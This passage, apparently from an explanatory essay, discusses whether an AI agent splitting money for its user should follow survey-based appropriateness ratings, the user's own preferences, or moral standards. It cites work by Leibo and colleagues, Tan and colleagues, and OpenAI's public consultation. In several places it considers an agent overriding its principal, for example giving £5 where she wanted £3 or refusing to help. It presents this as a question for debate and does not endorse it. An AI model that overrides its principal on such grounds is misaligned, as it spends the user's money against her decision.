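as long as this lies between nothing and the whole sum. Suppose Ana's work cost her the equivalent of €4 in effort and Ben did nothing. The theory says she should give him 5 + (0 − 4)/2 = €3. She keeps €7, and after subtracting her €4 of effort, both are €3 better off. It's an appealing answer, but the raters in Toulouse didn't give it. They preferred an equal split of the money, so an agent that relied on the theory would have misjudged them by about €2 under these invented costs.

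Need may matter as much as effort, but these experiments didn't vary it. If Ben has just lost his job, Ana's agent can learn very little from ratings of splits between two anonymous strangers. If Ana and Ben agreed on 70/30 before they started, the agent should follow the agreement, regardless of what strangers in a survey consider appropriate.

### Whose standard the agent should follow

Better studies could reduce these practical difficulties. But Ana might also ask why other people's ratings should affect what her agent does with her money.

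Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) offer one answer in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They criticise the usual idea of alignment, that an AI system should carry out its principal's intentions. They argue that people in a society will always want different things, and that they manage to live together because they have ways of settling and preventing conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. Ana and Ben don't need to agree about fairness in general if both can see that a split is within the usual limits. An agent that considers only Ana's wishes could start arguments that a tactful person would have avoided.

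But Leibo and colleagues accept that a shared sense of what is appropriate can be arbitrary and can keep bad behaviour going. Tan and colleagues add that some social norms are oppressive. If everyone at a firm thinks junior staff should get less of a joint bonus regardless of their work, Krupka-Weber ratings would show that view. An agent that followed those ratings would apply the norm every time, without the doubts that might lead a person to break it.

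Leibo and colleagues theorize that general norms govern how people treat strangers, while friends work out their own standards from their history together. For example, two friends may take turns paying for dinner. If Ben paid last time, splitting tonight's bill equally could be wrong by their standards, even if strangers rate it highly.

This supports the case for following Ana's preferences. It is her money, and she knows things about Ben that no survey covers. If she would give £3 and her agent gives £5, the agent has spent an extra £2 of her money to satisfy people who will probably never hear about it. She might then stop using it or switch to one that obeys her.

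The main objection is that Ana isn't the only person affected. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes aligning an AI system with its operator's goals (direct alignment) from aligning it with society's goals, which include effects on others (social alignment). Dividing a fixed sum always affects someone else, because any money Ana keeps reduces Ben's share.

Tan and colleagues also doubt that preferences are a firm enough basis for instructions, because people's preferences change over time, depend on the situation and are partly shaped by the norms around them. They think an AI system can reasonably learn a user's preferences for a narrow task, such as buying groceries. Splitting a bonus is different because other people have a claim on the money, though the task may look just as narrow.

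"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone affected. On this view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. It helps her make hard choices without making them for her, and it takes other people's interests seriously. If she wanted to harm someone, it might try to talk her out of it or refuse to help. Suppose Ana wants to give Ben £3 of an unexpected £10. That may be ungenerous, but it's hard to call it harm, which suggests that the agent should tell her how others would probably see the split and then let her decide.

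Krupka-Weber ratings are not a negotiated standard, because raters don't bargain or give reasons, and Ben may not be among them. But Tan and colleagues allow for standards that people *would* agree on if they negotiated, and the ratings could be useful evidence of these. A split that both dictators and recipients rate highly has a good chance of being one. Tan and colleagues also discuss a stricter test, on which a standard must be justified to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A high mean rating can't show that a split passes this test, because the minority who object may have a good reason.

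Someone might reply that independent moral standards should override both the ratings and Ana's wishes, because a majority of raters can be wrong and so can she. For example, if a contract entitles Ben to £6, it is wrong for Ana's agent to keep that money even if most raters would find it acceptable.

It is hard to decide what the moral standards are. Tan and colleagues say it is far from clear how to put abstract moral principles into practice, and they warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if one powerful AI system were to plan for everybody. Ana's agent has much less power, but its maker's employees would still be choosing moral rules for millions of users. Moral theories also differ on how to divide an unearned £10. One may favour equality, another may favour whoever needs the money more, and a third may allow Ana to do what she likes with it. They differ less on promises and deception,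 so it is easier to use moral standards to instruct an agent not to lie to Ben about the total than to instruct it whether to give him £4 or £5.

The easiest arrangement to defend seems to be letting Ana decide the split, within fixed limits such as keeping agreements and not deceiving Ben. The agent would use the ratings to set a default if she gives no instruction, and to warn her if her choice is likely to offend. Ana would then decide how much appropriateness should count, which the ratings don't show.

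Even a default can affect how much Ana gives. If she is like the average dictator in the 2013 giving version and never changes a default of 5/5, she will give Ben about £2.50 more out of every £10 than she would have chosen herself. The agent should therefore show her the default before first using it.

### Asking the public about the rules

Companies can also consult people directly about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes one attempt, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each by their own preferences, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave.

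For comparison, a language model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed mostly about political, sexual and graphic content and about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec itself.

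The consultation asked people what they themselves preferred, so it was closer to measuring personal views than a shared norm. This helps on questions where people misjudge each other's views, because nobody had to guess what the majority thinks. The participants' explanations could also reveal considerations that a four-point rating leaves out, such as whether Ben needs the money. But a ranking shows only which response someone likes best, not whether they find all four acceptable or none of them. The Krupka-Weber scale can distinguish these cases.

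In both methods, someone other than the participants decides how to use the answers. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the consultation suggested, postponed some, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. It also notes that they judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Krupka-Weber ratings have the same limitation, because raters never have to say how much money a more appropriate split is worth.

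OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind. A future consultation could ask about choices that the ratings don't settle. Researchers could show people the top-rated, above-zero and weighted rules, with the split each produces for £10, £1,000 and a bonus that one person earned. They could then ask which rule an agent should use and whether its principal should be able to overrule it. Half the participants could answer as someone in Ana's position and half as someone in Ben's, to see whether any rule is acceptable to both groups.
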